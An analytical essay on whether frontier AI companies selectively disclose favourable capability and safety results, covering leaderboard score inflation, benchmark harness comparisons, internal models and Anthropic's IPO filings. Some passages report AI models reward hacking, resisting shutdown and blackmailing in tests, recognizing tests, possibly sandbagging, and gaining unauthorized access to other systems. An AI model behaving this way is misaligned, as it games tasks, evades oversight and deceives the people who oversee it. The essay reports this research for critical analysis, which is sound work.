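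These remarks come closer than any score to linking what a company leaves out to an incentive. The first describes a company that does not run tests, so it would have no results to withhold. The second concerns politics as much as money, and a company could have the same worry even if it never needed another investor. The third describes companies that keep quiet to protect their image. The interviews were anonymous, so readers cannot tell whether any of these people worked at a frontier company, and the sample was small, with only ten volunteers.

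One other interviewee said that designing new ways to evaluate social impact takes a great deal of time, and another said their organization lacked the staff. Interviewees also explained that sensitive content gets the most attention because it is easier to define than bias and because businesses fear the embarrassment of a chatbot that produces hate speech. So customers' worries do seem to lead to some risk reporting, as the companies claim, but mostly about the risks that embarrass customers.

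The study leaves out tests for catastrophic risks such as bioweapons, where frontier companies do much of their safety testing. It also does not score capability reporting, so it can show that reporting on these seven topics is sparse, but not that it is sparser than reporting on capabilities.

One of its results suggests that profit is not the whole explanation. Non-profit developers averaged 0.56, the same as industry, while academic developers averaged 0.77 and government ones 0.36. If the wish to sell models were the only thing that kept these results out of reports, non-profits should have done clearly better than companies. One interviewee suggested that non-profits evaluate less because they have less money, so the two sectors may have the same average for different reasons. Some evidence for this is that non-profits reported environmental costs better than companies did once the researchers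 allowed for other differences. Even so, the equal averages suggest that forcing companies to ignore profit would not by itself fill the gaps in their reporting.

### Late reports and quiet pages

A company that eventually publishes everything can also favour capability news by releasing it first. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 with a table of benchmark scores, and published the model card about three weeks later. It defended the delay by saying the release was experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card because it did not consider it a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its model card in August. In each case, the company published capability results on the first day, when most customers and journalists were paying attention.

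Meta's Llama 4 is a milder case. Wan and colleagues note that Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but never did for Llama 4. Llama 4 did have a model card, which included an estimate of the carbon emissions from training.

A late or missing document is better evidence of bias than a low score, because readers can compare dates without guessing what the company knew. But the dates don't show whether Google finished its safety tests before the launch and delayed the write-up, which would be a disclosure problem, or was still testing the experimental version while people were using it, which would be a safety problem.

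Such delays should be rarer now that California's transparency act requires a report with each new frontier model. OpenAI, for example, promptly published a system card for its GPT-6.2 models, released in November 2026. Zvi had already written about the card in the week he reported the models' arrival, before reviewing their capabilities.

How prominently a company reports a result is harder to measure than when it reports it, and the scores above mostly don't measure prominence. A company earns the same point on the transparency index whether a result appears at the top of the launch post or late in the system card. Under this kind of scoring, Anthropic would get the same credit for the finding about its research pace in the Claude Opus 5.5 system card whether or not its launch post repeated it.

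Whether a company seems to emphasize capabilities or risks can depend heavily on which documents are counted. Suppose a launch post contains 20 capability results and 2 risk results, and the system card repeats all of these and adds 10 capability results and 48 risk results. The company has published 30 capability results and 50 risk results in total, so it would seem more open about risk. But a customer who reads only the launch post sees ten capability results for every risk result. A useful measure of emphasis would record whether each result appears in the launch post, the system card or both.

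### Grades for safety practice

The most recent broad comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, the campaign group that Tegmark founded. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. The grades run from A to F, as in American schools.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
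| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | B− |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | F | D |
| xAI | F | D− | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | F | F | D− |

Eight of the nine companies got a worse grade for assessing risks than for sharing information, and the ninth got the same grade for both. Taken at face value, the grades suggest that companies publish few risk results partly because they do not test enough. The reviewers complained, for example, that xAI had no data on whether its models could automate AI research, a dangerous capability that other developers test for.

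The comparison needs caution because the ten indicators for information sharing cover more than disclosure. They include whether a company endorsed a public statement on superintelligence, how it behaves towards safety regulation, and whether it answered the institute's own survey. A company could publish every test result and still lose marks for its political positions. The grades for risk assessment also need caution because they rest on public documents and survey answers, so they have the baseline problem however carefully the expert panel reads them.

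The Future of Life Institute reports in its index that Meta has a reasonable written policy on whistleblowers but actively enforces a non-disparagement agreement. This leaves outsiders with one less source of information about which tests exist.

Independent tests can partly fill the gaps in companies' own reporting. In December 2026, the AI safety startup Gray Swan launched a tracker with 17 benchmarks of how models misbehave, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8% of cases, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

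The two companies with low rates of reward hacking are the two frontier companies that had scored 60% on risk disclosure, and the two with high rates had scored 0% and 20%. This is roughly what one would expect if companies publish risk results when the results are good, but it would also happen if companies that test for misbehaviour learn how to fix it. A second benchmark fits the pattern less well. It tested resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Google's Gemini 4 models did best, with attacks succeeding less than 3% of the time. The disclosure scores also date from 2025 and concern older models, so the match on reward hacking could be a coincidence.

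## Whether companies overstate or withhold what their models can do

Counting what companies publish does not show whether it is accurate. There is evidence that companies have published benchmark scores that overstate what their models can do, which would add to a bias toward capabilities. There is also evidence that they have withheld information about models more capable than any they sell, which would be a bias in the opposite direction.

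### Publishing the best of many scores

Chatbot Arena is a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Its operator, LMArena, turns the votes into a rating for each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data from about two million of these contests between 243 models. It found that a few companies tested several private versions of a model on the site and published only the score of the version they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions shortly before it released Llama 4 in April 2025. Google tested ten between January and March, and no academic laboratory tested any.

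Publishing only the best of several scores inflates the result even when the versions are identical, because every score contains some luck. Suppose a company submits copies of one model whose true rating is 1,200, and each copy is equally likely to score 1,190 or 1,210. A single copy scores 1,200 on average. With two copies, the better score is 1,210 unless both score 1,190, which happens a quarter of the time, so the published score averages 1,205. With five copies, it averages more than 1,209.

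Real errors can be larger than ten points. If they follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, the best of 27 identical copies will score about 1,220 on average. That standard deviation is close to the uncertainty in Singh and colleagues' tests.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the site with two identical copies of a small model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097.

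LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the gap between the identical copies was within the margin of error. It was, but a company that publishes the luckier of two scores is exploiting that margin. LMArena's better argument is that people keep voting after a model's release, so the luck averages out. If the best of 27 copies starts 20 points too high on 2,000 votes and then receives 6,000 new ones, the excess shrinks to about 5 points. LMArena estimated the real effect at 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It added that any company could test models privately under a policy LMArena had published in March 2024. The AI company Cohere, which employs several of the paper's authors, had tested nine models this way since January 2025.

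The paper's largest estimates come from a simulation, and LMArena complained that the spread of scores in it was arbitrary. The paper also reports a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions and about 50 from testing twenty, which cannot both be right. LMArena's estimate is probably closer to the lasting effect, though LMArena has its own reputation to defend. But a model gets much of its publicity in its first days, before its inflated score has come down. LMArena has promised to mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes arrive, but only when a company has tested more than ten versions at once.

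Private testing gives users a better model if the versions really differ and the company releases the one that scores highest. This is doubtful for Llama 4. Meta denied reports that it had published scores from an internal version instead of the one it released, but LeCun later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*.

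### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, all of which people can solve. A model plays them through a harness, the software that controls which tools it has and what it remembers between moves. In September 2026 ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, tried GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. The standard one treats every company's model alike and lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other uses memory features that OpenAI designed, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results at six levels of reasoning effort, including these three:

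| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the opening paragraph of its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI claimed that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". With the standard harness, Astra scored about 63%. Further down, OpenAI compared the 99.9% with 7.8% for its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, both measured with the standard harness. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that Astra had used OpenAI's own harness, but did not mention there that the other models had not.

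TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the like-for-like comparison with Sol is 62.7% against 7.8%. TNW admitted that its launch coverage had repeated the false comparison. It also noted that Nvidia had built a harness that let Claude Opus 5 clear every level, so the 70-point lead over Opus 5 in OpenAI's table is weak evidence of which model is better.

OpenAI had a good reason to prefer its own harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. Turning on two memory settings raised Sol's score on the public puzzles from 13.3% to 38.3%. ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool Codex use these settings, so 99.9% may be more realistic for customers. Any developer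 can use them too, and TNW concluded that OpenAI was not hiding anything.

But OpenAI published that explanation five weeks before Astra's launch, so it knew that the harness alone could triple a score. It still compared Astra's score with the memory features to Sol's score without them, which exaggerated the progress between the two models. ARC Prize considers both harnesses legitimate and now reports both results. It described Astra as a major advance but said it was not claiming that the model was artificial general intelligence.

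OpenAI also changed several scores around the launch. Forlini reported that the draft OpenAI sent to journalists gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%. ARC Prize measured 98.6% at maximum effort and 99.9% at high effort, so OpenAI seems to have replaced the score at the strongest setting with the best score at any setting. OpenAI says in a note under its tables that it reports the maximum at any effort. Choosing the best of six scores is the Arena problem on a very small scale.

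Other changes were larger but did not last. Forlini compared archived copies of the launch post and found that Astra's listed hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, had gone from 4.2% to 2% and back. Claude Fable 5.1's listed score on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, fell from 87.8% to 78%, rose to 83%, and is now 87.8% again. Some edits helped Anthropic, whose Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 each gained one to two points on a health benchmark. OpenAI told Forlini that most scores vary by a few points between runs and that it made the fixes to give its best estimates. OpenAI reversed the biggest changes in Astra's favour, so confusion seems a better explanation than a plan to mislead.

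Readers could not easily have checked either set of numbers. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford told Forlini that the system card did not say how many questions the hallucination test had. A fall from 4.2% to 2% would mean one fewer error on a test of 50 questions and 22 fewer on a test of 1,000. Vincent Sunn Chen, who works on benchmarks at Snorkel AI, thought late changes were normal but wanted companies to report what had changed whenever they revised a score.

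An earlier dispute concerned OpenAI's o1 model and SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software. Reiter (2025) reports that Alejandro Cuadron reran the test and got much lower scores than OpenAI had reported. Reiter thought OpenAI's changes to the test could perhaps be justified but made comparisons with other systems meaningless. In both this case and the ARC-AGI-3 one, the problem was the comparison, since the score itself was defensible.

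### Who paid for FrontierMath

A company can also make a result look more independent than it is. The research group Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a collection of unpublished problems, in November 2024. A month later, OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model. It solved slightly over 25% of the problems, while earlier models had solved less than 2%, according to Fortune (2025). Epoch did not disclose that OpenAI had funded the benchmark until around the time of that demonstration.

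According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see the problems and solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch was still preparing. The contract barred Epoch from revealing OpenAI's role without permission. Epoch asked for permission before the November announcement but received it only ahead of the o3 launch. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about the arrangement. The Decoder reported that Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch accepted that the group should have pushed harder to be open about it.

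In a reply to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, the post that raised the issue, Epoch said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on the problems. Nothing in Epoch's account suggests that OpenAI broke this agreement. However, a developer that can see the solutions could still use them to choose between versions of a model, as companies did with Arena scores. Readers in December 2024 needed to know about the funding to judge the 25% score, and OpenAI controlled when they found out.

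OpenAI's models have since produced proofs that outsiders can check, which is stronger evidence of mathematical ability than any benchmark score. In the cases so far, companies have exaggerated their lead over rivals, or the speed of their progress, more than they have invented abilities that their models lack.

### Models that only insiders use

Frontier companies often have a better model in-house than the ones they sell, if only because testing takes time. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, collects the public evidence. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. It finished Voice Engine, which generates speech, in late 2022 and made it public in early 2024. An Anthropic employee said the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out.

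Stix and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is thin. It comes largely from what companies and their employees later chose to reveal, so it may miss the models that companies most wanted to keep secret. A long delay can also be a sign of care, and the report commends OpenAI's caution with Voice Engine.

The law requires companies to reveal little about models they have not released. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds that disclosure duties mostly begin when a company releases a model to outsiders. California's act is a partial exception, because developers must send the state quarterly summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use. But *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* notes that the act does not specify what developers should report about the models themselves.

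In TIME's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), Kokotajlo and the policy analyst Dean Ball proposed that a company tell the public when it first sees that a model has gained a major new capability, as defined in the company's own safety plan. The company would not have to explain how it achieved this, and a government institute could make the announcement without naming the company. Kokotajlo and Ball disagreed about a major AI bill that California's governor had just vetoed, but both argued that voters and lawmakers cannot sensibly decide whether to regulate AI if they do not know what companies are building.

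Many researchers expect more secrecy. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 people who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models capable of doing AI research internal, and only 20% expected a public release. One thought companies would train a large model and sell only smaller ones that imitate it, partly because rivals could copy a model on sale. Others expected secrecy to break down because companies need revenue, employees leak and the industry has a culture of boasting. These forecasts come from a small group and don't show what companies are hiding now.

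OpenAI has announced several achievements of unreleased models. In May 2026 it published one such model's disproof of a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results from an internal version of Astra about a month before that model's release. TNW's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* reported that the company published the manuscripts in October, many with proofs that a computer can check. They came from another unreleased model, and OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reported that Anthropic and Google had also announced mathematical advances, including some from an unreleased research model.

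These announcements give the public part of what Kokotajlo and Ball wanted, since they reveal what a model can do before anyone outside the company can use it. But OpenAI chose which results to announce, and successes alone do not show how reliable a model is. Willison (2026) noticed that OpenAI said each of its ten August results cost less than $2,000 but did not say how many other problems it had tried. At $2,000 per attempt, OpenAI would have spent $4,000 per success if it had tried 20 problems in all, and $200,000 per success if it had tried 1,000.

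OpenAI avoided this problem in February, when it ran an internal model on a challenge that outside mathematicians had written. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents the model's attempts at all ten problems, so readers can count the failures too.

### Why a company would hide a strength

In the disclosure models described earlier, a company stays silent when publishing would do it more harm than good. For an internal model, part of the harm is what rivals learn. A company that discloses how it divides its computing power may reveal, months before launch, that it has started training a new model. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* says that rivals may also speed up their own research if they see a company shift computing towards internal use. Kokotajlo and Ball's proposal protects a company's methods, but rivals would still learn that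 a capability is within reach, which may be worth a lot to them.

Stix and colleagues suggest a stronger commercial motive for withholding capabilities in the future. If a model can do the work of AI researchers, who are scarce and expensive, its developer may gain more by using it than by selling it. Selling it would also let competitors use it to catch up. The developer would then have reason to hide its greatest strength from customers, whereas a simple bias toward capability news would lead it to publicize that strength.

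Security is a good reason to withhold details that would help an attacker, but a weaker reason to conceal that a model is good at hacking. Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview was good at hacking while restricting access to the model.

Companies may also want to avoid regulation, and admitting that their models work for days with little human review could attract officials' attention. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* acknowledges that publishing only brief summaries would not remove this risk, because regulators who see the full details might still object. It proposes that developers report benchmark scores for their internal models at every major update, or at least every 90 days.

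If companies mainly feared regulation, they should say the least about AI that helps build AI, but the record is mixed. Anthropic disclosed that staff had used Mythos widely during the later stages of its development and that it had made them about four times as productive on average. This is a surprising disclosure if Anthropic wanted to avoid attention, although it also makes the model sound extremely useful.

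### When a company withdraws a benchmark

Companies sometimes correct their own measures, which ought to count in their favour. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped supporting SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark it had helped create. It had audited 138 of the 500 problems and found that at least 59.4% of these had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 problems, so a model that solved everything correctly could still fail 16% of the benchmark. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. The same year it withdrew support for SWE-bench Pro, another coding benchmark.

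The finding about training data was against OpenAI's interest, since it cast doubt on high scores that OpenAI and its rivals had advertised. But models often failed the 138 problems in the audit, and an audit of failures is much less likely to find tests that accept bad solutions than tests that reject good ones. Similarly, OpenAI began investigating ARC-AGI-3 when Sol's low score puzzled its staff.

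This habit can bias a company's results even if every correction is right. Suppose mistakes in testing make ten scores 5 points too high and ten others 5 points too low, so the average is correct. If the company investigates and fixes only the scores that seem low, the average will be 2.5 points too high. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because scientists in any field are more likely to recheck a disappointing result. A company could prevent it by auditing a random sample of its tests, including those on which its models did well.

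A company also loses little by withdrawing an old benchmark if most leading models already score well on it. Its choice of replacements matters more. The main coding table in Astra's launch post includes neither SWE-bench Verified nor SWE-bench Pro. Astra leads on three of the table's six measures, one of which is an internal OpenAI test that outsiders cannot rerun. It narrowly trails at least one Anthropic model on the other three. If OpenAI had dropped the old benchmarks to make sure that Astra won, it would presumably have chosen replacements that favored Astra more.

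### Capabilities or good news

These cases only partly support the claim that disclosure is biased toward capabilities. Companies publicize capabilities, but they also have reasons to hide some of the most important ones, and they advertise safety results when these are good. OpenAI introduced Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". Near the top of the same post, it reported that Astra never went beyond its authorized target in a hacking test, while Sol, without its usual safeguards, had done so 48% of the time. OpenAI displayed this risk information prominently, and it makes Astra look better.

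OpenAI's claim that Astra is the most intelligent model shows the same preference. OpenAI's own table includes the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, on which Astra scored 61.2 and came fourth of six, behind three Anthropic models. OpenAI also reported that Astra trailed those models on a well-known exam of expert knowledge. The bias is in emphasis, since the introduction leaves out both results and mentions only tests on which Astra did best.

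A bias toward "favourable claims about products on sale" is a better description of launch posts, but it is too narrow because OpenAI also publishes results that don't describe what a customer would get. Its mathematics manuscripts came from a model that nobody could buy. In the introduction to Astra's launch post, OpenAI also boasts of a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. It ran that test without the safeguards that customers' versions have, and the version it sold at launch refuses to write such attacks. Both results might still impress an investor or a recruit.

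The evidence best fits a bias toward disclosing results that make the company look good, whether they concern capabilities or safety and whether or not the model is for sale. This explanation is weakest for companies' silence about internal models, because outsiders do not know what has been left out. If companies have mostly withheld impressive and harmless abilities, trade secrecy would explain the silence better than a wish to look good.

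## Whether disclosure changes when companies raise money

If wanting investors' money biases disclosure, we should expect companies to publish more good news, or less bad news, shortly before they sell shares. AI companies have sold shares to the public only a few times, but companies in other industries have done so thousands of times, and accounting researchers have studied what they told investors beforehand.

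### What companies in other industries do

In *Voluntary Disclosure and Equity Offerings* (2000), Mark Lang and Russell Lundholm compared how many public statements were made by 41 listed companies that sold new shares and by similar companies that did not. Starting about six months before the sale, the sellers published much more, especially the kinds of information that managers could choose freely. The increase was largest where existing shareholders were also selling. It remained after adjusting for current and future earnings, so good results alone did not explain it.

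The extra information might simply have helped investors judge the shares, so Lang and Lundholm looked at share prices. Before the sale, prices rose both at companies that had disclosed at a steady rate and at those that had suddenly disclosed more. When the companies announced the sale, prices fell much further in the second group and kept falling afterwards. Lang and Lundholm thought this group had hyped its shares and partly succeeded, since investors bought before the price had fully corrected. But the companies made no more forecasts than usual, probably because securities law discourages forecasts before an offering.

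Nobody seems to have made a similar count for AI companies. One of the conditions was only weakly met in Anthropic's case, because existing shareholders supplied just 2.4% of the 980 million shares that Anthropic (2026) listed when it announced the price. However, employees could sell some of their shares once trading began.

Companies can also make their accounts look better before selling shares. They have some freedom in when they record income, and may, for example, record a sale before the customer pays. *Earnings Management and the Long-Run Market Performance of Initial Public Offerings* (Teoh, Welch and Wong, 1998) examined 1,649 IPOs for signs that companies had used this freedom aggressively. Over the next three years, shares in the most aggressive quarter of companies returned about 20 percentage points less than shares in the most conservative quarter, apparently because investors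 had trusted the reported earnings too much.

Ball and Shivakumar (2008) disputed this in *Earnings Quality at Initial Public Offerings*. They found that British companies reported more cautiously when they went public, which they attributed to closer scrutiny from auditors, regulators and investors. They also argued that the usual estimates of manipulation wrongly include the effects of rapid growth. A company going public may therefore report more cautiously in its audited accounts even while it makes more enthusiastic claims in its press releases.

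Anthropic's third-quarter results show how much the choice of profit measure can matter. Bloomberg reported an adjusted operating margin of 11%, according to Mowshowitz. On revenue of about $17 billion, that would be an adjusted operating profit of nearly $1.9 billion, whereas the S-1 amendment showed an operating loss of $567 million. Adjusted figures leave out certain costs, often including shares given to staff, so the two numbers can both be correct. But an investor who saw only the adjusted margin would have had a much more favorable view of the company's finances.

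A third study, *Do Managers Withhold Bad News?* (Kothari, Shu and Wysocki, 2009), covers disclosure in ordinary times. The researchers reasoned that if managers release good news as it arrives but let bad news accumulate, share prices should react more strongly to bad announcements. For example, if each piece of news is worth 1% of the share price, a company that announces good news at once but saves up bad news until it has five pieces will see rises of 1% and falls of 5%. They found stronger reactions to bad news for both dividend changes and managers' earnings forecasts. The difference was smaller at companies that faced a higher risk of lawsuits.

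If companies delay bad news all the time, a comparison of their disclosures in the months before and after a share sale could show no change even if the bias is large. Such a comparison is also hard to make for AI companies, which raise private money so often that few months are clearly free of fundraising.

### What a company may say during an offering

Under the Securities Act of 1933, a company generally may not offer shares to the public before it files a registration statement, and the SEC may treat earlier publicity that stirs up interest in the shares as an offer. After filing, the company can offer the shares, but written offers must generally take the form of a prospectus, the part of the registration statement that investors receive. The company can sell the shares only after the SEC declares the registration statement effective.

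The rules allow brief factual notices about the offering. Anthropic cited one of these exemptions, Rule 135, when it announced its confidential draft in June. The rules also let a company keep publishing the factual information it regularly gives customers, but if the company is not yet public, this exemption does not cover forecasts.

A table of benchmark scores therefore fits the rules more easily than a prediction that AI will cure most diseases or kill most people. The quiet period could lead an AI company to talk more about its products and less about distant dangers, even if nobody there wanted to hide them. It should also discourage the company from promising extraordinary benefits.

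Lawyers take these limits seriously because an interview can become part of an offering. In 2004, Playboy published an interview with Google's founders while the company was preparing its IPO. Google added the text to its prospectus, which made the founders' remarks subject to the same liability as the rest of the document.

Anthropic nevertheless kept discussing catastrophic risk for most of its offering.

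| Date in 2026 | Stage of the offering | What Anthropic or its chief executive published |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June | Confidential draft goes to the SEC | A notice of a few sentences |
| June | Draft remains confidential | An essay on AI that builds its own successors |
| September | Draft remains confidential | Amodei's first essay on slowing down |
| 26 October | Public S-1 | 93 pages of risk factors |
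| 10 November | Roadshow begins | A price range and a video for investors |
| 18–19 November | Pricing and first day of trading | A price of $83 and Amodei's message about safety |
| 30 November | 11 days after trading began | Amodei's second essay, which announced a delay in training |

The June essay, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, warned that people could be more likely to lose control of AI that can build its successors. This warning was unhelpful if Anthropic wanted to look like a safe investment, although the essay also portrayed the technology as enormously valuable. Amodei's second essay came out during the 25 days when securities dealers still had to supply buyers with a prospectus, and newly listed companies usually remain cautious in that period. Anthropic therefore had considerable legal room to discuss risk.

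Anthropic publicly presented the training delay as a virtue only after the listing. The quiet period may be an innocent reason for this timing, since a dramatic announcement about future models in the last weeks of an offering could have been legally awkward. Anthropic may also have preferred to raise the money first, and the dates fit both explanations.

AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* notes that the SEC requires a company to publish its S-1 and its earlier drafts at least 15 days before it starts pitching its shares in a roadshow. Anthropic published on 26 October and began its roadshow on 10 November, so outsiders had the minimum 15 days to study the filing. Many companies follow the same timetable, so the timing is weak evidence about Anthropic in particular.

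Anthropic's roadshow video also contained previously unreleased details of how its business works, including how it trains and runs Claude on four families of chips (Willison, 2026). Willison could not find a transcript from Anthropic, so he made one with transcription software.

### Liability and the price of silence

American law is stricter about omissions in an S-1 registration statement than in most other places. In Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors cannot sue under the main anti-fraud rule for a "pure omission", where a company says nothing about a subject. They can sue over a half-truth, where the omission makes something the company did say misleading. For registration statements, the 1933 Act also makes a company liable for omitting facts that the SEC's rules require it to state.

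Suppose an AI company publishes a launch post that doesn't mention a failed safety test. Investors will find it hard to sue if the post says nothing about safety, but they will have a much better case if it says the model passed every test. If the failure matters enough to the business, the company could have to disclose it in an S-1 even if it would prefer not to.

Damages in a suit over an S-1 can be very large. A buyer who sues can recover roughly the fall in the value of the shares, measured from no higher than the offer price. On 25 November, Anthropic's shares touched $73.85, which was $9.15 below the offer price, or about $10.3 billion across all 1.127 billion shares in the offering. At the December price of $122.18, buyers at the offer price had no loss to recover.

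Hanley and Hoberg (2012), in *Litigation Risk, Strategic Disclosure and the Underpricing of Initial Public Offerings*, studied two ways a company can protect itself from such suits. It can tell investors more, or it can set a low offer price so that the shares are less likely to fall below it. They compared the wording of successive versions of prospectuses from well over a thousand American IPOs and found that companies appeared to substitute one protection for the other. Fuller disclosure reduced the risk of every type of lawsuit they examined, while a low price reduced only the risk of the type most damaging to the underwriters.

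Anthropic may have used both. It disclosed a great many risks. It also priced its shares above the $70 to $78 range it had given at the start of the roadshow (Anthropic, 2026), but they still rose 17% on the first day. An analyst quoted in *Anthropic eyes $1.4 trillion IPO valuation* (2026) thought the company had set the range nearly 20% below market expectations so that investors could bid the price up. Setting a low range is an ordinary sales tactic, so the low price does not prove that Anthropic feared lawsuits.

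The SEC has also acted against companies that exaggerated their use of AI. In March 2024 it fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for false claims about the AI they used. In January 2025 it found that Presto Automation had misled investors about software that took drive-through orders, most of which needed human help. That April it sued the founder of Nate, a shopping app, who had raised more than $42 million. According to prosecutors, contractors were making the purchases that he said AI made.

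None of these cases involved a frontier developer, and all of them concerned overstated capabilities, not dangers that a company had left out.

### Why risk sections grow so long

SEC rules require companies to include a section explaining the material factors that make an investment speculative or risky. In 2020 the SEC tried to discourage long lists by requiring a short summary if the section runs over 15 pages. Anthropic's section is six times the 15-page threshold.

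Long lists of warnings make sense for a company that fears lawsuits. Suppose one more warning would reduce the chance of losing a $10 billion case by a tenth of a percentage point. The warning would be worth $10 million to the company, and it would cost almost nothing if investors skimmed past it. A reckless company would save money in the same way as a careful one and would pay no more for the warning, which makes the warning a poor signal in Spence's terms.

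SEC staff also often ask companies to remove reassuring remarks from risk factors, because listing precautions after a warning weakens it. The section is therefore one-sided by design, and companies put their reassurances elsewhere in the document. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic also described strict protections against misuse and claimed a "different approach from that of a typical company".

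A warning can mislead if the company describes something that has already happened as a mere possibility. In 2018, Google's parent company, Alphabet, told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed, although it had discovered a flaw that exposed users' data. A federal appeals court let the investors' case go ahead in 2021, and Alphabet later agreed to pay $350 million to settle it. An AI company may likewise mislead investors if it warns that its models "could" misbehave when they already have.

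### What Anthropic told investors

Wang and Soni of Reuters reviewed a draft of Anthropic's prospectus in late September, and Anthropic published the S-1 a month later. Comparing these documents with the company's earlier reports and essays gives a rough picture of how it described the same dangers to different readers.

| Danger | To investors | In system cards and essays |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting shutdown | Models could "resist shutdown" and show behaviour "resembling blackmail" | Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 84% of runs in one version of a test |
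| Recognizing tests | "A significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety" | Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of this in about 13% of transcripts from an automated assessment |
| Catastrophe | AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" | Agents could be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months |

Companies sometimes sound gloomier to investors than to the public. When Anthropic reported in 2025 that Sonnet 4.5 often recognized when it was being tested, it said that this did not undermine its conclusion that the model was safe, according to Fortune (2025). It also called the finding an "urgent sign" that it needed more realistic tests. A year later, it told investors that test awareness seriously limited its ability to judge whether models were safe. Newer models may have made the problem worse, but fear of being sued for false reassurance would also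 push Anthropic towards the gloomier wording.

The technical reports are much more specific. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 has separate sections for web, cryptography and network attacks. Its card for Claude Mythos Preview covers whether the model might deliberately do badly on dangerous-capability tests and whether it can hide a secret password. An engineer could use such results to decide which tasks to give a model, but couldn't use a warning that models might hide information.

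Anthropic also corrects these reports in detail. Three days after publishing a risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic (2026) clarified that testers had attacked only one key part of its monitoring system. The original wording had made the safeguard sound better tested than it was. Anthropic deserves credit for the correction, but the error shows how easily favourable mistakes can get into a document that no outside lawyer or auditor has to approve.

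News outlets disagree about what Anthropic told investors about blackmail. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the company said AI models, including its own, had already behaved in ways resembling blackmail. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* treats the warning as being about future systems. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists ‘existential risks to humanity’ as one of its risk factors*, which relied on Reuters' account of the September draft, notes that the company described some things that had already happened as possibilities.

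The outlets may have been describing different sentences, or Anthropic may have changed the wording between September and October. The version Mills describes would be more candid, and it would be easier to defend in court because Anthropic had published the blackmail result in May 2025. Mills also reports a similarly concrete disclosure about four models that had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during tests.

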